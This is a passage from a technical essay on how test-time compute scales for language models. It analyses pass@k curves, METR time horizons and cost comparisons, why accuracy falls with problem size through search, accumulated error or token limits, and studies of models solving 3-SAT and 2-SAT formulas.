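A power law also doesn't show whether the compute needed grows exponentially or polynomially with problem size. If the success rate falls exponentially with size, we get exactly the Beta(1/2, 1) distribution when the share of formulas above a given size halves with every 174 extra variables. If the success rate is 1/N², we get the same distribution when the share of instances larger than N is 1/N. Even if we recovered the distribution of success rates from a complete pass@k curve, which Levi shows is possible in principle, we still wouldn't know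 how those rates depend on size.

### When a plateau is only a gap

A flat stretch of the accuracy curve around k attempts means that few instances have success rates near 1/k, but the model may still solve harder instances with more attempts. Suppose half of a benchmark's instances have a success rate of 0.1 and the other half a rate of 0.00001. Accuracy reaches 50% by 100 attempts and is only 50.5% at 1,000, but it rises to 55% at 10,000 and 82% at 100,000.

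In AISI's large-budget tests, McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as having plateaued if, over the last doubling of the token budget, it was gaining less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. By that rule, the example above has plateaued at 1,000 attempts.

The same six models, given the same kinds of help, had very different accuracy curves on five benchmarks. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, all six were still improving at 10 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 11.9 points (±10.4). On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

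Since the models were the same, much of the variation must come from the benchmarks, though not necessarily from the hardness of their questions. HealthBench awards partial credit according to a doctor's checklist, whereas the pass@k formula assumes that each attempt either fails or succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues also caution that a flat curve may reflect their test setup, and that other tools or ways of dividing up the compute might produce larger gains.

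### Measuring cost against size

To tell whether compute grows polynomially or exponentially with instance size, we have to group instances by size and measure the compute each group needs. Each doubling of size multiplies the compute by a constant factor if growth is polynomial, and by an increasing factor if it is exponential. Under the exponential law with c = 0.0115, going from 250 to 500 variables multiplies the number of attempts by 7.3, and going from 500 to 1,000 multiplies it by 54. Under a quadratic law, both steps multiply it by 4.

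The measurement has to include instances the model fails to solve. If we averaged compute only over the solved instances, large instances could appear to need little compute, because the model would have solved only the easiest of them. Other properties, such as clause density, must also stay fixed as size grows.

Measurements over a narrow range of sizes can't distinguish exponential from polynomial growth. Between 900 and 1,000 variables, the exponential law predicts that the required computation grows by a factor of 2.2, as does a polynomial law proportional to N^7.6. The two predictions diverge only at sizes far from those we measured.

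### What a log-x chart shows about cost

In a Forethought piece, Ord argues that log-x charts make progress look better than it is. Ord calls an exponential rise in the resources needed "the characteristic signature of brute force" and notes that computer scientists use such a rise as a yardstick for intractable problems. Ord doesn't claim that OpenAI's o1 was brute force, since refined methods can also need exponentially more resources.

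Ord is right about the compute needed for additional percentage points. In both of the straight-line examples above, each additional 29 points takes ten times as much compute, whether the compute needed to solve an instance grows exponentially or quadratically with its size. But computer scientists call a problem intractable when that growth is exponential. The quadratic example is tractable by that standard and produces the same line, so a straight line on a log-x chart can't establish intractability.

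Ord also argues that real progress would show up as a steeper slope or a higher plateau, and that shifting the curve to the left is less impressive. In the exponential example, halving c doubles the slope, while cutting the compute per attempt to a third shifts the curve left and adds only 138 variables to the largest solvable formula. A left shift helps much more when compute grows quadratically with instance size, because the same reduction lets the solver handle instances 1.7 times as large at any compute budget.

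Slopes can also be compared only on the same benchmark. Removing every formula with more than 500 variables from the exponential example would double the slope to 58 points per tenfold increase, without any change to the solver.

Ord's strongest example is OpenAI's o3 model, which did far better than o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. But the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and OpenAI had published no results for the two models at the same cost. Ord put the cost of the high-compute version of o3 at about $3,000 per task, compared with $3 for an untrained person.

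### Comparing compute with human cost

If the size of a task is hard to define, the time a skilled person needs to complete it can be used instead. METR, a research organization, uses human working time to measure what AI agents can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR published a chart showing how several models' horizons grew as spending per task increased.

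In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used this chart to calculate what models cost per hour of human work. People cost about $120 per hour whatever the length of the task. At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, the models ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Near the limits of their abilities, Grok 4's hourly cost rose to $13, and o3's rose to $350 on tasks of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour.

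Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and warned that some of METR's reported progress might be too expensive to use in practice. The chart included few models, and the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models appeared to be estimates based on o1.

Ord's two cost figures for GPT-5 are too few to tell whether cost grows polynomially or exponentially with task length. He puts the cost at about $13 per hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour for two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. Both figures fit a cost proportional to task length raised to the power 3.3, but they also fit a cost that doubles with every 16 minutes of task length. For an eight-hour task, the polynomial law predicts about $22,000 and the exponential law more than $1 billion.

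The calculation can also overstate hourly costs. METR's chart shows the maximum that a model may spend on a task, and Ord divides this by the model's time horizon. But the horizon depends partly on the model's successes at longer tasks. Suppose a model costs $10 per hour on tasks of every length and needs some successes on four-hour tasks to reach a two-hour horizon. The spending limit must then be at least $40, and dividing $40 by two hours gives $20 per hour.

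Redwood Research objects that rising compute per task isn't worrying in itself, because a person also costs more on a longer task. It proposes reserving the term "inference scaling" for cases where the model's cost rises as a fraction of the human cost. If a newer model completes tasks twice as long for twice the compute, that fraction stays the same, and the same gain could be repeated without making AI less competitive with people.

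Redwood Research expects the compute each model needs to rise in proportion to task length at first. Beyond some length, further gains take disproportionately more compute, though newer models reach longer tasks before this happens. Where answers are easy to check, there may be a wide middle range in which doubling the task length takes eight times the compute. Compute would then grow as the cube of length, which is polynomial and close to one of the two readings of the GPT-5 figures. Redwood's charts use invented numbers as illustrations, and its judgment that most progress in 2025 probably didn't come from unsustainable spending is an informed guess.

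Both sides accept that a model becomes less economical near its limits. They disagree about how much of the progress from one model to the next depends on spending a larger share of what a human would cost. We could test this by fixing that share, say at 10%, and seeing how quickly the time horizon grows across models.

Comparing a model's cost with the human cost addresses an economic question, and the result can differ from a comparison with instance size. If people and models both needed exponentially more time as a puzzle grew, and at the same rate, the model's cost would remain a constant fraction of the human cost. There would be no inference scaling by Redwood Research's definition, but neither people nor models could feasibly solve large puzzles.

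### Gains on easy, medium and hard questions

With a perfect checker, doubling the number of attempts raises the chance of solving an instance most when that chance is 50%, taking it to 75%. After one attempt, the instances that gain most from doubling are those with a per-attempt success rate of 50%. After 100 attempts, they are those with a rate of about 0.7%. As the budget grows, the instances that gain most are therefore harder ones.

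Wunderlich and colleagues also measured gains by difficulty in their MMLU-Pro tests of Llama 3.1 70B. They ran the model 20 times on each question and called a question easy if the model got it right more than 75% of the time, hard if less than 25% of the time, and medium otherwise. The table shows average accuracy across the methods they tested.

| Compute relative to one answer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
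|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 53.0% | 8.4% |
| 1 to 5 times | 95.6% | 58.6% | 13.6% |
| 15 to 20 times | 96.6% | 61.5% | 17.4% |
| Total gain, in points | 2.2 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

More than half of the accuracy gain in each difficulty group came with the first fivefold increase in compute. Hard questions gained the most percentage points, but they also had the most room to improve. Extra compute removed 39% of the initial errors on easy questions, 18% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones.

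The gain on hard questions is much smaller than a perfect checker would allow. If every hard question had a success rate of 8.4%, 17 attempts would include a correct answer 78% of the time. Even with the most uneven mix of success rates below 25% that has the same average, they would include one 33% of the time. The methods reached only 17.4% because they had to choose an answer without knowing which ones were correct.

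Sorting questions by their success rate over 20 runs also involves some luck. A question with a true success rate of 30% has a 24% chance of being placed in the hard group, and its accuracy would then seem to improve on a fresh run even without extra compute.

The questions in the useful range also differ by model. MIRI found that larger models gained more per token on harder and longer tasks, while smaller models gained more on easier ones. We would expect this if a small model's success rates on hard tasks are too low for extra compute to matter.

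McFadyen and colleagues found a similar difference between generations of models. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeded in at least two of five runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and the increase was larger for harder tasks on TerminalBench, FrontierMath and a set of computer security challenges. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. This pattern is tentative because the FrontierMath sample was small, but it suggests that an older model's plateau is a poor guide to where a newer model's curve will flatten.

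## Why accuracy falls with problem size: search, accumulated error and answer length

The previous section's examples assumed that success rates fall exponentially as instances grow, as they do when a solver has to search. But language models also get worse at larger versions of problems that need no search, such as adding up a list of numbers. In both cases, accuracy plotted against problem size can stay near 100% up to some size and fall close to zero soon after.

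Three causes can make accuracy drop sharply as problems get larger. The number of possibilities to search may grow exponentially with size, small errors may accumulate over a long series of steps, or the reasoning and answer may need more tokens than the model can produce. Extra compute affects each cause differently, so a forecaster needs to know which one is responsible for a given drop.

### How each cause limits problem size

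When the compute needed for search grows as 2^(cN), halving it lets the same total compute solve problems with only 1/c more variables. For Schöning's 3-SAT method, that is about 2.4 more variables, whether the previous limit was 50 or 500.

Now suppose that there is nothing to search. A solution takes n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and the model never repairs a mistake. If errors are independent, the first step is right with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and all n with probability

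(1 − e)^n.

When the error rate per step, e, is small, the success rate over n steps, (1 − e)^n, is close to exp(−en), so it depends only on the error rate multiplied by the number of steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the number of steps the model can complete at any given success rate. For example, the number of steps that half of all attempts complete rises from 69 to 138 when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%.

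A token limit caps the number of steps a model can take, however accurate it is. At 100 tokens per step, a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't finish a solution that needs more than 640 steps. Doubling the limit doubles this cap, but that helps little if the number of steps required grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

| What limits the model | Improvement | New limit, if it was 100 |
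|---|---|---|
| Search costing 2^(0.415N) | Half the cost | 102 |
| Errors at a constant rate per step | Half the error rate | 200 |
| Token limit, length proportional to N | Twice the limit | 200 |
| Token limit, length proportional to 2^N | Twice the limit | 101 |

Pass@k alone can't show whether search or accumulated error is responsible, because repeated attempts can make accumulated error look like search. With a 1% chance of error at each step, the success rate over n steps is 2^(−0.0145n), which is close to the 2^(−0.0115N) we used for DPLL with restarts. Each doubling of the number of attempts then adds about 69 steps to the length that can be solved at a given success rate. If a benchmark's solution lengths are evenly spread, pass@k plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts is a straight line.

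### Cliffs on problems that need no search

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The models have 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The four tasks were adding n whole numbers, checking whether n brackets are properly nested, deciding whether a string of n binary digits has an odd or even number of ones, and finding the number at a given position in a list. A simple program can do any of these in time proportional to n, so NP-hardness can't explain a sharp drop in accuracy as n grows.

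Accuracy nevertheless fell roughly exponentially as n rose to 500. Laber and colleagues subtracted the floor at which accuracy levels off, then measured the decay scale, which is the increase in n that reduces the remaining accuracy to about 37% of its starting value. On addition, the decay scale rose from 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. If errors at each number were the only cause, these figures would correspond to error rates of 3.7% and 0.27% per number. The decay scale grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling a model's size let it handle lists about 1.6 times as long.

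Laber and colleagues' results are good evidence that accuracy cliffs don't require search, but weaker evidence for a constant error rate. Both versions of the statistical model they compared assume exponential decay, so the good fit doesn't rule out other shapes. They also counted answers unfinished after 75,000 tokens as wrong, so the measured accuracy partly reflects the token limit. On long bracket problems, the smaller models scored close to zero, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because they often gave no answer.

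Even a peak in difficulty near a threshold doesn't prove that search is the cause. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a random list of equalities between variables and asked whether two of the variables must be equal. This is equivalent to checking whether two points in a random network are connected, which a program can do in linear time. With n variables, a large connected group forms when each possible equality is included with probability about 1/n, and it contains nearly every variable once that probability reaches about ln n/(n − 1). DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning made the most errors near ln n/(n − 1), while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, made the most near 1/n, where the chains between variables are longest.

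R1's error rate rose from 0.04% for chains of three equalities to 0.78% for chains of seven. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to errors multiplying along the chain. But if the error rate per step were constant, chains of seven would fail only about 0.09% of the time. Each additional link roughly doubled the error rate, so something besides the number of steps must also make longer chains harder.

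How problem size is measured can make a decline in accuracy look more sudden than it is. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested whether eight models could tell if a statement followed from a set of rules and facts written in Prolog, a programming language for logic. Only one rule could establish each conclusion, so the models never had to abandon a wrong branch. Beyond depth 10, most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5, the best of them, scored 67% at depth 20.

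Depth counts only the rules on the longest chain in a proof. Most rules have several conditions, and the proof must establish each one using further rules. The median input therefore grew from 350 tokens at depth 4 to 2,543 at depth 10 and 62,000 at depth 22. Even if the error rate per rule were constant, accuracy would drop abruptly with depth, because the number of rules grows exponentially.

### The half-life model of agent tasks

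Tasks such as fixing a software fault don't divide neatly into steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured their length by how long they take a person. The model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human working time. The success rate on a task of length t is then

2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, which equals METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks.

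The model predicts that the tasks an agent can complete 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it can complete 50% of the time, and that for 99% they are about one seventieth as long. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. In the model, halving the failure rate per minute doubles both horizons, which explains why METR found both doubling at the same rate, about every seven months. Ord judged that the model's exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter, but left a formal comparison to others.

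People's success rates fell more slowly. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. If their failure rate had been constant, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, the figure for six hours.) People may be better at recovering from mistakes, but the curve also combines people of different abilities, which alone would flatten it.

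Differences between tasks have the same effect on curves for AI agents. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the rest have one of 100 minutes. The overall success rate is 50% on 26-minute tasks. On 52-minute tasks it is 36%, rather than the 25% expected from a single half-life, because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task.

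Later analyses found that success rates fell more slowly than the half-life model predicts, and in 2026 Ord concluded that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success-rate curves can't establish this, because a curve of the usual shape that suggests a falling failure rate could also come from tasks with constant or even rising failure rates, as long as some tasks are harder than others.

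Running an agent several times on each task shows how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao reanalyzed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that failure rates decline over the course of a task. For several leading models, they appeared to rise. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a task that takes an hour in total.

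Zhao tested this assumption on a different task, a chain of calculations in which each step multiplies the previous value by a number from one list and adds a number from another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there. When the same chain continued to 48 steps, the model got the first 24 right in only 573 of 800 runs. A constant error rate would have made the two results about equal. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens.

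A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had an even larger loss when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that loss. Both tests show that a longer task can raise the error rate on steps the model could otherwise do, which a single half-life doesn't capture. Because the tests used artificial arithmetic, they don't show how large the effect is in METR's tasks.

### Problems with a minimum reasoning length

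Some problems need long reasoning even from a model that makes no mistakes. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Reasoning About Reasoning* for a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In their version, only a fixed amount of information about the earlier text can reach each new token.

Three problems each require a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input: determining whether a string contains more ones than zeros; whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last number, give a multiple of some fixed number; and whether a path connects two points in a network. The proof constructs pairs of inputs with different correct answers. If the reasoning is too short, each new token receives exactly the same information for both inputs, so the model gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong.

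In Tomlinson and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2's token use grew roughly in proportion to input size on all three problems, and accuracy fell substantially when they set the token limit too low. With any fixed limit, accuracy must therefore drop sharply at some input size. Compute rises faster than the token count because the model has to take account of all the earlier text when generating each new token.

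For NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP, the minimum number of reasoning tokens for the worst instances grows faster than any polynomial, unless P = NP. This is because a computer can simulate a transformer in polynomial time for each token it writes. If polynomially many tokens were always enough to solve such a problem, the simulation would solve it in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

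These bounds can't explain all of Laber and colleagues' results. Under this theory, a model needs no extended reasoning to find an item in a list or to decide whether the number of ones is odd or even, yet accuracy on both tasks fell as the problems got larger.

### *The Illusion of Thinking* and the replies

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size and reported that accuracy collapsed once the puzzles were large enough. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple rule gives every move, so the puzzle requires no search, but n disks take 2^n − 1 moves.

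The table assumes, for illustration, that a model gets one move in a thousand wrong and uses ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors | Tokens to list the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 40,950 |
| 14 | 16,383 | effectively zero | 163,830 |

Accuracy collapses between 8 and 12 disks, although the error rate stays constant. A limit of 64,000 tokens would also prevent the model from writing out the solution for 13 or more disks. A plot of accuracy against the number of disks therefore can't show whether the model reasoned incorrectly or ran out of tokens.

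Lawsen made the objection about token limits in a 2025 reply and pointed out that some of the Apple team's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Under the puzzle's rules, six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds three, so a model would score zero on these puzzles however well it reasoned.

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed a test that avoids both problems. They gave models a shuffled list of one-way links between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another. A path always existed, and a standard program can find it in linear time. They measured difficulty by lookahead, which is how many links deep a search must go to tell which first link leads to the goal. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini did well at low lookahead, but their accuracy dropped abruptly at around 100 to 200, or earlier when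 the starting point had many outgoing links.

The two reasoning models rarely reached the token limit, so it doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. Their outputs got shorter as lookahead increased. Similarly, Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025) found that models working on Tents, a logic puzzle on a grid, reasoned for longer as the grid grew, but only up to a certain size.

A model can reason too briefly even when it hasn't reached its token limit. Tomlinson and colleagues proved a minimum reasoning length for some problems, including finding a path through a network. If that bound applies to real models, a model whose reasoning gets shorter as the network grows must eventually fail. Raising the token limit wouldn't help, but training the model to reason for longer might.

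Accuracy also fell because models misread the list of links. Rameshkumar and colleagues examined 20 cases in which R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15, it overlooked a link partway along the correct route, and in 5 it missed a link from the starting point. It then searched the remaining branches correctly and found nothing. Accuracy fell even on long chains with no branches, where the only task is to find each next link in the list, but every model was nearly perfect when the links were listed in the right order.

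### How far newer models have moved the cliffs

Accuracy may fall sharply with problem size for one generation of models but barely fall for the next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on logical proofs of up to 64 lines. The models had to fill in formulas and rule names hidden from each proof, and an answer counted only if the completed proof was valid. Small differences in accuracy per blank therefore have a large effect on the chance of completing a proof. With 60 blanks, an error rate of 1% per blank gives a 55% chance, while 0.1% gives 94%.

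Accuracy fell to nearly zero by 30 to 35 lines for most of the 14 weakest models. It declined only gently for the four best and stayed almost flat for Gemini 3.1. Not counting minor formatting errors, overall scores rose from 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 96% for Gemini 3.0 and 98% for Gemini 3.1.

However, accuracy still dropped sharply, only at longer lengths. On a separate set of 50 proofs with between 323 and 946 lines, Gemini 3.1 scored 34% and GPT-5.4, the best of the four models tested, scored 38% (both ±13 points). At a constant error rate per line, Gemini's 98% on proofs with a median of 25 lines would imply roughly 72% on proofs with a median of 400. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also report that the blanks in the long proofs were easier to fill from nearby lines. So either the error rate per line rises in longer proofs, or some attempts failed because of the limits of 100,000 reasoning tokens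 and 30 minutes.

The shift is smaller on Zheng and colleagues' equality problems. With 144 variables, the highest error rate at any density was about 3.4% for an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, and about 1% for the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 (with reasoning) and for GPT-5-mini.

If the point where accuracy drops sharply moves from about 30 lines to several hundred, that suggests accumulated error more than exponential search. With accumulated error, cutting the error rate tenfold makes the reachable length ten times longer, whereas with search that takes compute proportional to 2^(cn) for n variables, cutting the compute tenfold adds only about 3.3/c variables. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a better search method can also reduce c, as survey propagation does for 3-SAT.

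### Tests that separate the causes

An evaluator can start by recording how many tokens the model uses at each problem size and how often it reaches the token limit. If every failed answer stops at the limit, the evaluator should raise it before drawing conclusions about the model's reasoning. In Al-Negheimish and colleagues' Prolog tests, the Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens even at depth 10. The other models' reasoning stopped getting longer as depth increased, so a higher limit might help them less.

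Exponential growth in tokens as problems get larger suggests search, while polynomial growth suggests a fixed procedure. On Laber and colleagues' list task, doubling the length of the list made correct answers only 1.43 to 1.48 times as long. They measured only correct answers, which could understate the growth if long attempts fail more often.

Varying one feature at a time can separate the effects of input length and reasoning depth. Al-Negheimish and colleagues wrote programs of about 2,600 tokens and asked questions at several depths about each one. The average accuracy of four open models fell from 86% at depth 0, where the answer is one of the listed facts, to 68% at depth 10. The same models had scored 99% at depth 0 in the original tests, where the depth-0 inputs were only 133 tokens long. Longer inputs and deeper reasoning therefore both reduced accuracy.

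Checking intermediate results gives the clearest evidence of accumulated error. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the 48-step calculation as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. The error rate fell to that of a short task. The new prompt also had shorter lists and none of the model's earlier reasoning, so the improvement didn't come only from removing earlier mistakes.

Checking each step can greatly reduce the compute a long task needs. If a model has a 1% chance of error on each step, it completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts, so repeating the whole task until it succeeds takes about 23 million steps on average. If a checker catches each error at once and the model repeats only that step, the expected total is 1,010 steps. An evaluator who measured only complete attempts would predict that the compute needed grows exponentially with the number of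 steps, even though the task with a checker takes only about 1% more steps than an error-free run.

Step-by-step checking helps much less with search. A wrong choice, such as setting a backbone variable incorrectly in 3-SAT, may not violate any clause until much later, so a checker that looks only for violated clauses can't detect the mistake when the solver makes it.

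## Language models tested on satisfiability problems

Random 3-SAT formulas near the satisfiability threshold require search, and an ordinary solver can determine whether each one is satisfiable. Several research groups have given these formulas to language models to see whether the models fail on the ones that take solvers longest. If they do, a forecaster could estimate how much test-time compute a model would need for larger formulas by running a solver on them. Most of the experiments used small formulas and modest token budgets, and researchers disagree about whether a solver's running time predicts a model's failures.

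### Formulas with up to 15 variables

Hazra and colleagues tested five models on about 5,000 random formulas with at most ten variables, at densities from 1 to 11. In one version, the prompt listed the clauses as numbers. In the other, each variable was a dish and each clause was a person with three likes or dislikes. The model had to choose dishes so that at least one of each person's preferences was met, or report that no choice would work.

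GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high densities. In the hard region, where some formulas are satisfiable and others aren't, their accuracy fell to about 10%. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the five that reasons at length before answering, was more accurate in the hard region than the other four were in the easy ones.

Crude guessing can produce a similar dip in accuracy. With ten variables at density 8, the expected number of solutions is 0.02, so a program that always reports "no solution" is right at least 97% of the time. At density 1 there are only ten clauses, and a random assignment satisfies them all 26% of the time. At density 4 neither guess works well, because most formulas have a solution but a random assignment succeeds only 0.5% of the time. The four weaker models did better on formulas with more solutions, as we would expect from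 guessing, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions.

R1's written reasoning looked much like DPLL. The model guessed values, followed their consequences and backed up after contradictions. Unlike a solver, it sometimes stopped before it had tried every branch, skipped a clause, or treated a variable as still set after undoing the guess that set it. Accumulated error can therefore limit a model even on problems that need search.

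R1's token use rose with density and stayed high well past the threshold, where a solver's running time falls. When R1 found no solution with one approach, it often tried others before concluding that none existed.

Ten variables are too few to measure a hardness exponent. There are only 1,024 assignments to try, and exponential and polynomial growth look alike at this size. Going from five variables to ten multiplies the running time of Schöning's exponential-time method by 4.2 and a running time proportional to N² by 4. Hazra and colleagues found that R1's output grew polynomially with input length, but an exponential curve could fit about as well over this range.

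*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the range to 15 variables. For each size from 4 variables up, the researchers generated 20 formulas at half the threshold density, 20 at double, 20 near the threshold, and 20 near the threshold with exactly one solution. Nine models attempted each formula five times. The table shows six of the models. Its last column shows what five attempts would achieve if every formula were equally hard for the model.

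| Model | One attempt | At least one of five correct | If all formulas were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 35.1% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.6% | 43.1% | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.8% | 85.8% | 99% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.3% | 95.2% | over 99.9% |
| o1 | 88.9% | 98.4% | over 99.9% |
| o3-mini | 96.1% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Five attempts at each formula helped less than they would have if all the formulas had been equally hard, so each model's failures were concentrated on particular formulas. Part of the gain is also unusable in practice, because an evaluator can check a proposed assignment but has nothing to check when the answer is only "no solution".

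Even the reasoning models got markedly worse above ten variables on formulas with a single solution. Each combination of size and type had only 20 formulas, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ±22 points, which is too wide to fit an exponent to the decline.

### The bias towards "satisfiable"

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models on much larger formulas. They used 320 random formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. MiniSAT's search effort on formulas of this size peaked near the threshold, as it usually does.

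Most of the models answered "satisfiable" at almost every density. Their accuracy was therefore close to 100% at density 3.5 and close to zero at density 5 and above. At density 5.5, at most 5% of formulas with 75 variables have a solution. GPT-5's share of "satisfiable" answers did fall as density rose, but later and more gradually than the true share of satisfiable formulas.

The models showed no peak in difficulty at the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also prompted each model to report how many guesses it had made and how many dead ends it had reached, and these counts didn't peak there either. The counts are weak evidence about the models' effort because they may not match the reasoning the models did. Token counts would have been a better measure.

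The direction of the bias differs between studies. Hazra and colleagues saw models declare long formulas unsatisfiable because the formulas looked complicated. In Balachandran and colleagues' tests, models without extended reasoning often proposed an assignment when none existed, and they did worse at twice the threshold density than at half the threshold density.

Yes-or-no questions leave a narrow range between chance and perfect accuracy. *SATBench* (2025) turned formulas into 2,100 logic puzzles told as stories. The best model, o4-mini, correctly answered 65.0% of the hard unsatisfiable puzzles. A coin flip would score 50% on these, and always answering "unsatisfiable" would score 100%.

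### Pairs of nearly identical formulas

Zhang and colleagues tested models on pairs of formulas so that a biased guess would not be rewarded. They started with an unsatisfiable formula and made a small edit that gave it a solution. They first tried negating one literal, then replacing one with another variable, then deleting one clause. A solver confirmed that each edited formula was satisfiable. The two formulas in a pair have almost the same length and density, so neither can reveal the answer.

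Their measure, the accurate differentiation rate, is the share of pairs in which the model gets both formulas right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 50% and a differentiation rate of zero. Flipping a coin for each formula gives, on average, an accuracy of 50% and a differentiation rate of 25%. If a model gets every satisfiable formula right and 60% of the unsatisfiable ones, its accuracy is 80% and its differentiation rate is 60%.

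Let r be the share of satisfiable formulas the model gets right and u the share of unsatisfiable ones. The paired score is at least r + u − 1 and at most the smaller of r and u. It equals r × u if the two answers in a pair are independent. Any model that ignores the formula and answers "satisfiable" with a fixed probability therefore scores at most 25%.

Zhang and colleagues made 70 pairs at each problem size. With five or ten variables, paired scores were close to 100%. With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 was about 50% accurate, and models without extended reasoning mostly had paired scores below 20%, no better than guessing. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50.

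The lower GPT-5 figure is hard to interpret because only about 20% of its runs at 50 variables finished. A pair counts as correct only if both runs finish, so at most about 20% of all pairs could be correct. The 35% must therefore be a share of the finished pairs, which may have been the easier ones. The unfinished runs don't show whether GPT-5 would have succeeded with more time, which would have been the most useful result for a forecaster.

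Zhang and colleagues also used an unusual set of formulas, generated at densities from 3.5 to 4.0 and filtered to keep only the unsatisfiable ones. Most formulas with 50 or more variables have solutions at these densities, so the ones that don't may contain an unusually short contradiction, and exponents measured on typical formulas may not apply to them.

Zhang and colleagues then translated the pairs into vertex cover problems, in which the solver must choose a limited number of points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. The translation preserves the answer, but GPT-5's paired score at 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%. Part of the drop could come from the size of the network, since the usual translation turns a formula with 25 variables and 94 clauses into a network of 332 points.

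Across all the models, answers to the two versions agreed 75.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of stable decision rules, but a model that always answers "yes" would have 100% agreement.

### Failures on 2-SAT

Some models also fail on satisfiability problems that need little search. In 2-SAT, a clause such as "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, and a program can decide satisfiability in linear time by following these implications. Zhang and colleagues built pairs of 2-SAT formulas with up to 50 variables. GPT-5 had a high paired score at every size, while Claude Opus 4 got almost no pairs right beyond ten variables.

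The contrast between GPT-5's results on 2-SAT and 3-SAT is some evidence that search itself causes failures. With 50 variables, GPT-5 could still follow implications reliably on 2-SAT, but it usually ran out of time on 3-SAT. The comparison isn't exact, because the 3-SAT formulas had longer clauses and probably more of them.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models on 2-SAT formulas with a known structure. In one family, a chain of implications leads from a literal to its negation and another leads back. The literal can therefore be neither true nor false, so the formula has no solution. The paper uses ten formulas for each setting and words each in six ways, for example as rules about which doors may be locked. The table shows how often three of the seven models correctly answered that there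 was no solution.

| Clauses | Qwen3-Next | GPT-OSS | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| 20 | 97% | 93% | 18% |
| 50 | 82% | 57% | 12% |
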